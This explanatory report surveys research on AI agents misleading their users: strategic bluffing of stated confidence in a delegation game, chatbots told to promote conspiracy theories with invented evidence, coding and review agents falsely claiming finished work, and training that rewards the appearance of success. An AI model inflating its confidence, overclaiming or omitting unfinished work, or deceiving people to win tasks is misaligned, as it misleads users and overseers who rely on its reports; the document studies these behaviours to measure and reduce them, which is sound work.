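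### Cheap talk

Cheap talk is a message whose sender faces no extra penalty if it is false. An agent's statement "I'm 95% sure" is cheap talk if nobody penalizes the agent for being wrong.

An agent that earns a fee whenever the user delegates, and nothing otherwise, gains from getting every task, including those it will probably fail. If users delegated when an agent said it was 95% confident but not when it said 60%, every agent of this kind would say 95%, and users would learn nothing from the figure.

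Cheap talk can carry some information when the two sides' interests partly agree. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes a sender who knows a number and a receiver who acts on the sender's message. It shows that the sender in effect reports only a range that contains the number. The messages can be more informative when the two sides' preferences are more alike.

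For example, suppose an agent's chance of success is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The user wants her estimate of that chance to be as close as possible to the truth, but the agent wants it to be as close as possible to the truth plus 0.1. She can't take exact figures at face value, because an agent with a chance of 0.50 would then say "0.60". But she can believe the words "low" and "high" if agents say "low" below 0.30 and "high" above it. She takes "low" to mean 0.15 and "high" to mean 0.65, the middle of each range. An agent at exactly 0.30 wants her to believe 0.40, which is halfway between those two estimates, so either word suits it equally well. Every other agent does best by using the word that matches its range.

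The agent could credibly use up to five different words if it wanted her estimate to be only 0.02 too high, but none if it wanted her estimate to be at least 0.25 too high.

### Costly signals

A costly signal is harder or more expensive to send for senders who lack the quality it is meant to show. The standard account is economist Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which examines how employers can learn anything from applicants who all want to look productive.

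In his main example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2, and the employer can't tell them apart. Reaching education level y costs a less productive worker y and a more productive one y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who has reached some level y* and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker skips the education if 1 > 2 − y*, which holds when y* is above 1. A more productive worker gets it if 2 − y*/2 > 1, which holds when y* is below 2. Any y* between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly, although education makes nobody more productive in the example.

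The same reasoning gives a general condition. If being believed is worth B, a signal separates good agents from bad ones when

cost to a good agent < B < cost to a bad agent.

A signal fails this test if it is equally hard for everyone to send, no matter how hard that is. For example, a longer explanation takes more computing time, but the extra time is about the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

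A guarantee can help customers tell a good agent from a bad one if only the good agent's developer can profit while offering it. Suppose an agent costs almost nothing to run and charges $10 per task, and its developer promises to pay the customer G dollars if the task fails. If a good agent fails 10% of the time and a bad agent fails 70% of the time, the guarantee costs their developers an average of 0.1G and 0.7G per task, respectively. Only the good agent's developer profits if 0.1G < 10 < 0.7G, which puts G between about $14 and $100. Refunding the fee isn't enough, because the bad agent's developer would still earn $3 per task on average. If customers notice only half of the failures, the minimum G doubles to about $29.

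Spence argued that signaling costs take the place of a reputation for people who are in the market too rarely to build one. New agents also lack a reputation, so a guarantee would be most useful for them.

Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009) studies a case between cheap talk and models of verifiable information, in which a sender can withhold facts but can't lie about them. In this middle case, lying is possible but penalized, and the sender tends to exaggerate while the receiver tends to allow for it. An agent's stated confidence may well fit this case, because an agent that says it is 95% sure and then fails can lose future work.

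### How the Confidence Game works

Arghal and colleagues built their delegation model to study that trade-off between a fee now and work later. They call it the Confidence Game. The agent is either honest, in which case it always reports truthfully, or strategic, in which case it reports whatever earns it the most. It is also more or less able, meaning that a larger or smaller share of tasks is easy for it. The user knows neither fact, but has an opinion about how likely each is. Each round goes as follows:

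1. The agent learns whether the task is easy or hard for it. The user can't see this.
2. It reports high or low confidence.
3. The user either delegates and pays the fee, or does the task herself.
4. If she delegates, the agent keeps the fee whether or not it succeeds, and she sees the result. Otherwise she doesn't find out how it would have done.
5. She revises her opinion of the agent's honesty and ability.

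Over two rounds, the user bases each decision only on the current round, while a strategic agent weighs this round's fee against the next round's.

Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting by strategic agents is not an equilibrium, meaning that at least one side could do better by changing its behavior alone. In the last round, the agent no longer needs to protect its reputation, so it always claims high confidence if doing so wins the task.

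The gain from overstating confidence is less obvious in the first round, because a failure might cost the agent its next fee. But suppose the user expected every agent to report honestly. She would take a high report to mean that the task was easy, and would blame any failure on bad luck, since easy tasks sometimes fail. An agent with a hard task could therefore claim high confidence, collect the fee and keep its reputation. Once agents do this, the user is no longer justified in expecting honest reports.

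### An example with dishonest agents

Take the user whose threshold for delegating is 0.70, with a task worth 100, effort of 40 and a fee of 10. For every agent she might meet, 60% of tasks are easy, with a 0.9 chance of success, and the rest are hard, with a 0.3 chance. Honest agents report truthfully. Dishonest ones always claim high confidence. If h is the share of honest agents, the chance of success after a high report is

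(0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × (1 − h) × 0.3) / (0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − h)).

The numerator counts successes on easy tasks and on hard tasks that dishonest agents reported as easy. The denominator counts all high reports.

| Share of honest agents | Chance of success after a high report | What the user does after a high report | Her average result per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.90 | Delegates | 72 |
| Half | 0.75 | Delegates | 64 |
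| A quarter | 0.70 | Either | 60 |
| A fifth | 0.69 | Does the task herself | 60 |

When half of the agents are honest, the user still delegates to an agent that reports high confidence, but her gain from having agents available is only 4 instead of 12. When a fifth are honest, she stops delegating, and the honest agents lose the easy tasks, which they would have completed 90% of the time.

Knowing about the dishonest agents doesn't help her much. If a fifth of agents are honest, she averages 59.2 by taking every report at face value and 60 by ignoring the agents, compared with 72 if all of them were honest. Ignoring them recovers only 0.8 of the 12.8 she lost, and she can't recover the rest because she has no way to tell which high reports are true.

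### When reputation restrains an agent

The dishonest agents in this example bluff every time, which is the best strategy in a last round. In the first round, how much they bluff depends on how much users already trust them.

Suppose the user thinks an agent has a 50% chance of being honest, and that dishonest agents always bluff. If the agent claims high confidence and fails, her belief in its honesty falls to 15% by Bayes' rule. She needs at least 25% to delegate, so the agent loses its next fee. If it succeeds, her belief falls only to 45%, and she will delegate again.

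An agent that bluffs on a hard task therefore earns one fee now and has a 70% chance of losing one later. If it values both fees equally, bluffing is worthwhile. Bluffing every time stops being worthwhile only if the agent gives the current fee less than 0.7 times the weight of the next.

Even a patient agent still bluffs sometimes, on about 43% of hard tasks in this example. If it never bluffed, the user would go back to blaming failures on bad luck, and the agent could then bluff without losing the user's trust.

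More trust makes the problem worse. If the user thinks an agent is more than about 65% likely to be honest, her belief stays above 25% after one failure. In a two-round game, the agent then loses nothing by bluffing, so it bluffs on every hard task, however patient it is.

Arghal and colleagues find the same pattern in their fuller model, where the user is also learning about the agent's ability. In that model, agents may also understate their confidence to mislead her or avoid a visible failure, but only if she thinks honest agents are a minority.

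### A language model in the agent's role

The researchers then had gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, play the agent. They told the model in the prompt that it was a strategic, high-ability agent, that its report need not match the truth, and that it should maximize its total payoff. They also told it its exact chance of success, either 85% or 15%, so a false report couldn't be an honest error. They repeated this 4,000 times, varying how far the user trusted the agent and how much the current fee counted.

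The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks where it had a 15% chance of success. It almost never understated its confidence on tasks where it had an 85% chance, reporting high confidence on 98% of them.

The model bluffed 72% of the time in situations where the theory says it should always bluff. It also had to state what it expected to earn from each report, and these figures suggest why it didn't bluff more often. It thought the user would delegate after a high report about 68% of the time in situations where she was certain to. It also underestimated how well its reputation would survive a failure. A model that understood the user better might therefore bluff more.

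How often the model bluffed depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. The 56% figure comes from a version that asked the model to work out the payoffs before choosing. Under four other versions, it bluffed on 62% to 86% of hard tasks. Because the 56% figure describes one model under one prompt, it is weak evidence of how often agents in general bluff.

A second test used 478 real mathematics questions. The model answered each question and stated its confidence, once when asked plainly and once as a strategic agent in the game. This test measured discrimination as average confidence on right answers minus average confidence on wrong ones, instead of using the AUC.

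| Measure | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Accuracy | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Overconfidence (confidence minus accuracy) | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Discrimination | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Accuracy when confidence was 0.90 or more | 0.868 | 0.740 |

Overconfidence doubled, but only about a third of the increase came from higher stated confidence. The rest came from lower accuracy, which isn't manipulation by the definition above. The researchers couldn't establish why the model got more questions wrong in the game, but it may have had more to read and think about.

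The fall in discrimination is better evidence that the incentive made the model's stated confidence less informative. In the game, the model stated a confidence of exactly 1.0 more than half the time. If a user with a delegation threshold of 0.80 had delegated whenever the model reported 0.90 or more, that would have been the right decision when the model answered plainly but the wrong one in the game.

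### How much the user loses

Arghal and colleagues estimated the harm by comparing what users would gain from agents that bluffed as often as gpt-oss-120b did with what they would gain if every agent were honest. A user who took reports at face value would lose 68% of the gains from delegation. With the prompts that led to more harmful reporting, the loss rose to as much as 85%.

Even a wary user who knew exactly how often agents bluffed could not have recovered 71% of the 68% loss, because the reports no longer contained the information she needed, as in the example where a fifth of agents were honest. Warning users about overconfident agents would therefore recover less than a third of the loss.

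More capable agents reduce the loss but don't eliminate it. If every agent is strategic and fewer than 64% are highly able, a user who believes their reports does worse than someone with no agent. Even if all the agents are highly able, she loses 36% of the gains that honest agents would have brought.

These figures depend partly on the assumption that strategic agents always claim high confidence in the second round, where about two thirds of the loss occurs. The researchers measured the model's reports only in the first round. The calculation also assumes that less able agents bluff as often as able ones, but when the researchers tested this in 20 situations, the less able agent bluffed somewhat less.

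### If agents are not paid per task

The game assumes that an agent earns a fee for each delegated task, even if the agent fails at it. A company that charges for usage earns money in much the same way. A company that sells subscriptions gains nothing directly from one more task, and it may lose a customer who notices a failure. It still benefits if people come to depend on the product, so it has some reason, though a weaker one, to let its agent sound sure.

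The model receives no money in either case, so it has a motive to win tasks only if its instructions or training give it one. In the experiment, the prompt explicitly gave it one. The result shows that a model will distort its confidence when it has such a motive, but not how many commercial agents have one.

Paying only for successful work wouldn't solve the problem. An agent with a 0.3 chance of earning 10 still expects 3 from a task it will probably fail, so it still has a reason to want the task. It has to lose something when it fails. With the guarantee described earlier, a payment of about 33 would make an agent lose money on average on any task where its chance of success was below 0.70, the user's threshold.

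Another approach is to reward accurate reports. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) studies an agent that earns a score for stating its confidence accurately and also benefits when the user approves it for a task. The paper shows that the agent no longer reports truthfully if approval depends on the report in the way that would best serve the user. But the user can predict the exaggeration and require a higher stated confidence to allow for it.

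Under the scoring rule described earlier, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q², so an agent that states q when its true chance of being right is p loses (q − p)² on average compared with reporting honestly. Suppose approval is worth 0.04 to the agent, on the same scale as the score. If the user approves reports of 0.70 or more, any agent with a chance between 0.50 and 0.70 gains by claiming 0.70. If she requires 0.90 instead, an agent at 0.70 would lose exactly 0.04 by claiming it. Agents below 0.70 would lose more than approval is worth, so they report honestly and don't get the task. Agents between 0.70 and 0.90 exaggerate and get it. If the user wants only agents with a chance above 0.70, the higher requirement selects the right ones, although many of their reports are false.

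This is a costly signal, because the expected penalty for claiming 0.90 is larger the less likely the agent is to succeed. But to set the bar, the user has to know how much approval is worth to the agent. If it is worth more than 0.09, no bar works, because an agent whose chance of success is slightly below 0.70 would claim even 1.00 to get approval. Someone must also score the reports against results, which a developer can do during training but a first-time user can't.

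### More rounds and real users

The game has only two rounds, while someone might use an agent hundreds of times. Arghal and colleagues argue that the second round can stand for the whole future, with a larger weight if the agent has more to lose. This simplification is reasonable, but it leaves out some of what happens over a long relationship. As the user sees the agent build a track record, its own reports matter less to her. She might also delegate a few small tasks to test the agent, which the user in the model never does. The game therefore fits a new user better than an experienced one.

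It also assumes that she revises her beliefs exactly as Bayes' rule requires, and none of the experiments with gpt-oss-120b involved people. In the delegation experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people moved their estimates of an AI's accuracy only about half as far as they should have. If they are equally slow to change their minds about honesty, agents can bluff more before users stop delegating to them. In the example above, one failure should lower the user's belief in the agent's honesty from 50% to 15%. If her belief fell only half as far, it would end up at about 33%, still above the 25% she needs to delegate, so the agent would lose nothing by bluffing.

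However, real users can also protect themselves in ways the model leaves out, such as checking a result before they accept it. Doula, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ran a pilot study with 180 participants to test a system that encouraged checking. According to Arghal and colleagues, the system gave participants feedback on every answer and scored their decisions. Participants checked more often and accepted wrong recommendations without checking about half as often. But the AI's way of signaling uncertainty was fixed in advance, so the study can't show how well people cope with an AI that adapts its signals to get past them.

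### What people think of a chatbot that misleads them

A misleading agent might give itself away by seeming less helpful or trustworthy. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four relevant experiments with 3,996 American adults. The experiments used chatbots without tools and concerned conspiracy theories, not the chatbots' own abilities.

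Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a chatbot. The researchers had told the chatbot to argue for or against the theory, and in three of the experiments they had allowed it to invent evidence.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points among people whose chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points among those whose chatbot argued against it. The gap between 13.6 and 12.1 could easily be due to chance. The standard version of GPT-4o promoted conspiracies just as readily and had similar effects.

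Participants liked the chatbot that promoted the theory better. The first experiment gave these averages:

| Rating | Argued for the theory | Argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| New information (1 to 10) | 6.15 | 5.14 |
| Strength of arguments (1 to 5) | 4.11 | 3.84 |
| Collaborative rather than adversarial (−2 to 2) | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Rise in trust in AI (on a 1 to 7 scale) | 0.52 | 0.37 |

The difference in trust was small, and trust rose in both groups. People also rated the two chatbots as about equally unbiased, even though one was promoting a falsehood.

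Participants may have given these ratings because they liked being agreed with, so the ratings don't show that people prefer false claims to true ones. Participants had picked theories they half believed, and one chatbot agreed with their suspicions while the other challenged them. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to test a chatbot that truthfully supports something the participant already suspects. The result is worrying either way for a developer that trains on user ratings, because participants gave higher ratings to the chatbot that left them with less accurate beliefs.

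### Corrections and an instruction to be accurate

Some participants had talked with a chatbot that promoted a theory. After the conversation, the researchers told them that the chatbot might have used false information. A second chatbot then rebutted the first one's false claims one by one. In the first experiment, this lowered belief in the theory by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started.

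The damage was therefore reversible, but under very favorable conditions. The correction came immediately, and the second chatbot could read the whole conversation, including the instructions to mislead. A user whose agent has exaggerated isn't told about it. The experiment also doesn't show how well a correction would work weeks later, after the person had acted on the belief.

In the third experiment, the researchers told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of false claims in its arguments for conspiracies fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and those arguments raised belief by an average of 4.6 points instead of 11.9. Arguments against conspiracies remained about as effective as before. The researchers recruited this group separately, and its members were about ten years younger on average than those in the earlier experiments, which could explain some of the change.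 But the chatbot also behaved differently, because in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't try to, and often argued against it.

Accurate statements could still mislead. In the third experiment, belief in the theory rose by about 5 points even in the conversations with the most accurate claims. A chatbot can pick out the suspicious facts and leave out the ordinary explanation. An agent could do the same with its own abilities, for example by truthfully mentioning the 20 contracts it translated well and omitting the five it got wrong. Telling it to make only true statements wouldn't prevent this.

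The fourth experiment used four leading models from early 2026, all since superseded, with their normal safeguards and permission to invent evidence.

| Model told to promote the theory | Tried to do so | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

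GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead, which shows that developers can build a capable model that mostly resists such instructions. Of the other three models, the one that made the fewest false claims changed people's beliefs at least as much as the other two, so an agent that makes few false statements can still mislead people.

People were more careful about what they would say in public. In the same experiment, participants wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. Arguments against a theory changed these posts a great deal, but arguments for one had little effect, even with the models that had raised belief by about 20 points. Belief didn't always lead to action here, much as trust doesn't always lead to reliance, and an agent that wins a user's trust may still not get her to act when her own reputation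 is at stake.

In all four experiments, people who trusted AI more at the start changed their beliefs more, whichever way the chatbot argued. Frequent AI users changed theirs less. The researchers didn't assign people to use AI more or less often, so experience may not be why they changed less, but the pattern suggests that people who trust AI and have rarely used it are the easiest for a misleading agent to persuade.

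## False reports of finished work

Recent studies have found that many of the reports agents make after a task are false. These reports ought to be easier to get right than the confidence an agent states beforehand, which is a prediction. They describe something that has already happened, and the agent's log lists every file it opened and every command it ran.

### Why users depend on the report

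A user could read the log herself, but she delegated the task to save time. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) note in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that developers often hand over a job and come back to a report without following the steps in between. Agents that continue the work in a later session also rely on earlier reports, so one false statement can affect their work too.

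A first-time user depends on the agent's report more than an experienced user does, because she has no earlier reports to compare with results. The result of the current task may not show whether the report is true either, since a review that finds nothing wrong looks the same whether the agent read every file or half of them.

### Overclaim, omission and admission

Suppose a user asks an agent to review 100 files and it opens only 80. It could report this in three ways:

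| What the agent writes | Kind of report |
|---|---|
| "I read all 100 files and found two problems." | Overclaim |
| "I found two problems." | Omission |
| "I found two problems. I did not open the 20 files in the archive folder." | Admission |

An overclaim is a report of work that the agent's log shows it did not do. If an agent says it finished a review but left 20 files unopened, that is an overclaim even if those files turn out to be fine. In an omission, the agent doesn't mention the unopened files but doesn't claim to have reviewed them either. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) counts both as misleading because both can leave the user thinking that the review was complete.

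Overclaims differ from hallucinations and sycophancy. A hallucination is a false statement about the world or about a text the agent has read, and checking it may require outside research, whereas the agent's own log is enough to expose an overclaim. Sycophancy is agreeing with an opinion the user has expressed. An agent that overstates how many files it opened for a review is not being sycophantic, because the user expressed no opinion about the number.

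An agent lies only if it asserts something that conflicts with its own judgment. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that notes in its reasoning that one test failed, then immediately reports that all the tests passed. Testers who had only the log and the report would know that the report was wrong but not whether it was dishonest. Similarly, the log of the 100-file review shows that the agent left 20 files unopened, but not whether it had registered that when it wrote the report.

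### How OverclaimBench works

Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench, a test in which agents review a large set of files and write a one-page brief. They planted defects in the files to see whether incomplete reviews missed anything important.

| Task | Files | Planted defects | One of the defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 | The service stores full payment card numbers |
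| Review of an infrastructure configuration | 100 | 1 | A fraud alarm has its response switched off |
| Release check of a payments service | 221 | 4 | A batch operation checks permission for the first account only |
| Review of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 | A proof contains an incorrect step |
| Planning from a software team's backlog | 519 | 3 | A nightly backup reports success while failing |

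The tasks were long but feasible. For each of the eight commercial models, all the files fit into the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The prompts contained no pressure to hide anything and included an instruction to explain how the review had been scoped. An agent that opened only half the files could therefore have given an accurate report by saying so.

The researchers tested twelve models, 20 times on each task. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, which left 1,140 runs. A program then searched each log for text from the files. It counted a file as opened if the agent had seen at least one line that appeared in no other file. If an agent had left any files unopened, another model, Claude Opus 4.8, compared the agent's report with the list of opened files and labelled the report an overclaim, an omission or an admission.

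### How often the reports misled

Agents left at least one file unopened in 774 runs (67.9%). They claimed a complete review in 52.8% of those runs, didn't mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in 19.6%. Counting both the false claims and the omissions, 80.4% of the incomplete runs were misleading.

Some overclaims were extreme. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full. A report that left out unfinished work could still contain only true statements. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote truthfully that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but it didn't mention that it had never opened 85 of them. In one admission, Claude Opus 5 said that it had read 74 of the proofs line by line and described 113 unread ones as "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

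To a user who saw only the report, a claim of a full review was at most 47% likely to be true. Agents made that claim falsely in 409 runs and opened every file in 366, so the figure reaches 47% only if they claimed a full review in all 366. Reports that mentioned no gap were hardly informative, since at most 37% of them followed a complete review, compared with 32% of all runs.

### Differences between models

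All the models misled the user in most of their incomplete runs, but in different ways. The last column in this table covers incomplete runs only, and the others cover all runs.

| Model | Opened every file | Overclaim | Omission | Admission | Incomplete runs that misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 36% | 0% | 25% | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 31% | 8% | 21% | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 35% | 5% | 20% | 66.7% |
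| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 39% | 1% | 13% | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 8% | 54% | 20% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 42% | 5% | 10% | 82.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 48% | 14% | 13% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 55% | 30% | 15% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 42% | 15% | 10% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18% | 28% | 46% | 8% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 34% | 22% | 3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 44% | 31% | 3% | 96.2% |

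Claude Fable 5 and Grok-4.6 misled the user equally often when they left files unopened. Fable nearly always did so by claiming a full review, while Grok usually didn't mention the unopened files. Grok's omission may be less harmful, since a careful user might notice it and ask.

Stronger models did more of the work, but their reports were no more accurate about what they had left out. GPT-5.6 Sol was almost twice as likely to open every file as Luna, the lightest model in the same family, yet both misled the user in about 95% of their incomplete runs. Choosing a more capable agent would therefore mean fewer incomplete reviews, but the reports on those reviews would be no more trustworthy.

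### What the incomplete reviews missed

Agents that overclaimed missed 58.2% of the planted defects, about 1.8 times the 32.4% missed by agents that opened every file. Agents that did not mention the gap in their coverage missed 42.0%, and those that admitted it missed 76.8%.

A larger share of the admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were harder to spot, so the high figure for admissions doesn't necessarily mean that honest agents do worse work. The mix of tasks may also have affected the other comparisons, so the ratio of 1.8 doesn't isolate the effect of leaving files unopened. But reading clearly mattered, since agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had seen all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they hadn't.

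If an agent admits that it did not finish, the user at least knows that something remains to be checked. Suppose half of all codebases contain one serious defect, and an agent reviews a codebase and finds none. If the agent opened every file and misses defects at the rate above, the chance that the codebase has a defect is still about 24%. If the review was like the overclaimed ones, the chance is about 37%, but the user has no reason to think it is higher than 24%.

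In 17.8% of the runs where the agent opened every file, it still saw less than half of the lines.

### The effect of subagents

Some agents can start subagents, which each do part of a job and report back to the main agent. Smyth and colleagues ran six of the models another 1,200 times, requiring subagents in half of the runs and forbidding them in the rest.

| Measure | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
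|---|---|---|
| Runs that opened every file | 43.0% | 67.5% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete runs that misled | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| All runs that misled | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents improve coverage but not honesty. This is true of incomplete runs, but a user doesn't know in advance whether her run will be complete. Requiring subagents lowers her chance of getting a misleading report by about a third, because far fewer reviews are incomplete.

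The remaining incomplete runs may have been more misleading because the main agent had to rely on its subagents' reports, much as a user has to rely on the main agent's. Subagents turned many incomplete reviews into complete ones, and the ones left over may also have been more misleading because their gaps were smaller and easier to overlook.

### How far the results apply

The AI judge labelled each of the 774 incomplete runs eight times, and for 91.1% of them it gave the same label every time. Most of the disagreements were between overclaims and omissions. This consistency doesn't show that the labels were right, and the judge was a Claude model assessing other Claude models.

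A stricter measure than counting a file as opened after a single line would have found more incomplete reviews. The omission label is more debatable, because an agent planning a team's work can sensibly search 519 documents without opening each one. Readers who think such an agent doesn't need to list what it skipped could count only the explicit overclaims, which make up 35.9% of all runs.

The 1,140 runs cover only five review tasks. Smyth and colleagues developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus and chose large sets of files partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior. The rates come from long, tedious reviews, so they may be much too high for a simple job such as renaming a folder.

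### Reports from real use

Yang and colleagues studied reports that coding agents had written for real developers. They randomly sampled 500 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of recorded sessions, and picked one report from each where they could. After they removed reports that weren't about work, 435 remained. One author labeled each report by comparing it with the conversation and log that preceded it, and another checked the labels. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim, and 57 contained three or more.

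This category is broader than overclaiming, since it also includes mistaken explanations of why a program failed. The researchers separately examined 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were inaccurate or unsupported. In 69.3% of these, the agent had overstated the success of its work.

Often the agent had also done real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the changes to a different copy of the project from the one the user had asked for. The passing tests would have made the report more convincing, but they did not check where the changes went.

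Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked at 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something an agent had done. In 22.58% of these episodes, or about 3,640, the agent had reported inaccurately on its own work. At most 18% of the sessions therefore contained such an episode, and fewer if some contained several. But developers can object only to false reports they notice, so the share of sessions with false reports could be much higher.

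False reports also made up a growing share of these episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. This may not mean that agents gave false reports more often, because developers' objections of all kinds became less frequent. Taken separately, neither agents in code editors nor command-line agents showed a statistically significant rise. Command-line agents had the higher share of false reports and made up more of the later data, which could explain at least part of the increase.

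*Babysitting AI Agents* used complaints on Reddit. In 4,367 posts, the researchers found 6,623 descriptions of agents failing at delegated work, and in 679 of them (10.3%) the agent had misreported its own actions. These figures answer different questions, so they can't be averaged or ranked:

| Study | Result | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | 80.4% | Test runs in which the agent left files unopened |
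| Smyth and colleagues | 54.6% | All test runs |
| Yang and colleagues | 37.24% | Sampled reports from real coding sessions |
| Tang and colleagues | 22.58% | Episodes in which a developer objected |
| *Babysitting AI Agents* | 10.3% | Failures that people described on Reddit |

The figure from Yang and colleagues comes closest to telling a user how likely a given report is to contain something false. But it is based on sessions that developers chose to publish, and abandoned sessions may be missing. It also isn't independent of the figure from Tang and colleagues, whose data included SWE-chat.

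The Reddit study also surveyed 73 experienced agent users, and the kinds of failure they rated most serious were also the ones they rated hardest to notice. People who had experienced a failure rated it easier to notice than people who hadn't did. Experience may have taught them what to look for, but people also can't report a failure they never noticed. How often a failure came up on Reddit was unrelated to how many survey participants had experienced it, which is another reason not to treat 10.3% as a rate.

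False reports matter more when users catch them late. Yang and colleagues followed cases where the user had noticed the problem and the agent had conceded it. Sorting out the problem took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were three messages and 5.6 minutes, so a few cases took very long.

### Research write-ups

Agents can also overstate what their research has achieved. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by Epoch AI, a research group. Agents tried to invent a method for training AI models that would match one from a recent paper they hadn't seen. In that paper's method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

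The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing, but the best attempt achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement. Their write-ups overstated the results. The study covered only one research problem, so it can't show how often agents exaggerate their results. It is still a warning for users who can't repeat an agent's experiments and have to judge the work by its write-up.

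### What developers' own tests report

Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing its tests and known problems. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's 2026 cards for the Claude 5 models score "false completion claims". The card for Opus 5 says that the model can pass on subagents' claims without checking them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors found in coding sessions. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) adds that the card also reports occasional cheating. Cheating is a separate fault, though an agent that cheats and reports success may commit both.

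The system cards show that developers know about the problem, but a card may not predict what a user will see. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a Redwood Research essay from April 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt says that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 oversold their work far more than their system cards had led him to expect. He attributes part of the difference to his unusual use of the models, which involved very hard tasks and long periods without supervision. Both models are now out of date, but a new user with an unusual task could likewise find that an agent oversells its work more than the developer's tests suggested.

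### Training that rewards the appearance of success

The most common explanation for false reports is that training rewards work that looks finished. Suppose that during training an agent is asked to review 100 files, and a grader gives 1 point for a report that the review is complete and 0.6 for a report that it is incomplete. The grader normally reads only the report, but if the grader checks the log and finds a false claim, the agent gets nothing. The agent loses 0.1 points for opening the last 20 files, perhaps because training penalizes long runs. On a harder task, it loses 0.5 points for finishing.

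| What the agent does | No checks | One log in five checked | Harder task, one log in five checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes and says so | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Stops early and claims to have finished | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Stops early and admits it | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

If the grader never checks the logs, training favors falsely claiming that the work is finished. Checking one log in five makes finishing the work the best choice on the easier task, but not on the harder one. There, admitting that the work is unfinished scores better than a false claim only if the grader checks more than two logs in five. Smyth and colleagues point to a similar pattern in a report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The report found that cheating was concentrated in METR's hardest tasks.

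Smyth and colleagues also suggest a version in which the grader never rewards a false report. If the agent can finish every training task, learning to do the work and learning to say it is done earn the same reward. The two lead to different behavior only when a user assigns a task tedious enough to cut short.

The best evidence that graders have this effect comes from OpenAI. Smyth and colleagues report that in its 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI blamed the false claims of an earlier model, o3, on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models, released after this change, still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete runs on OverclaimBench. The training clearly didn't solve the problem. It may have helped, but nobody has tested the same models without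 it.

### An early experiment on human approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues showed experimentally that training on approval can make errors harder to spot. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers build an automatic scorer that imitates people's ratings and then train a model to score well.

The researchers trained two small models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. They first watched how people checked code and found that people usually tried only a few simple tests, so they rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. Then 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

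After the models were trained, people approved the programs 14.3 percentage points more often and the answers 6.0 or 9.4 points more often, depending on the scorer. The share of correct outputs barely changed. With one of the scorers, people's approval rate for wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The question-answering model learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and failed only on cases that people were unlikely to try.

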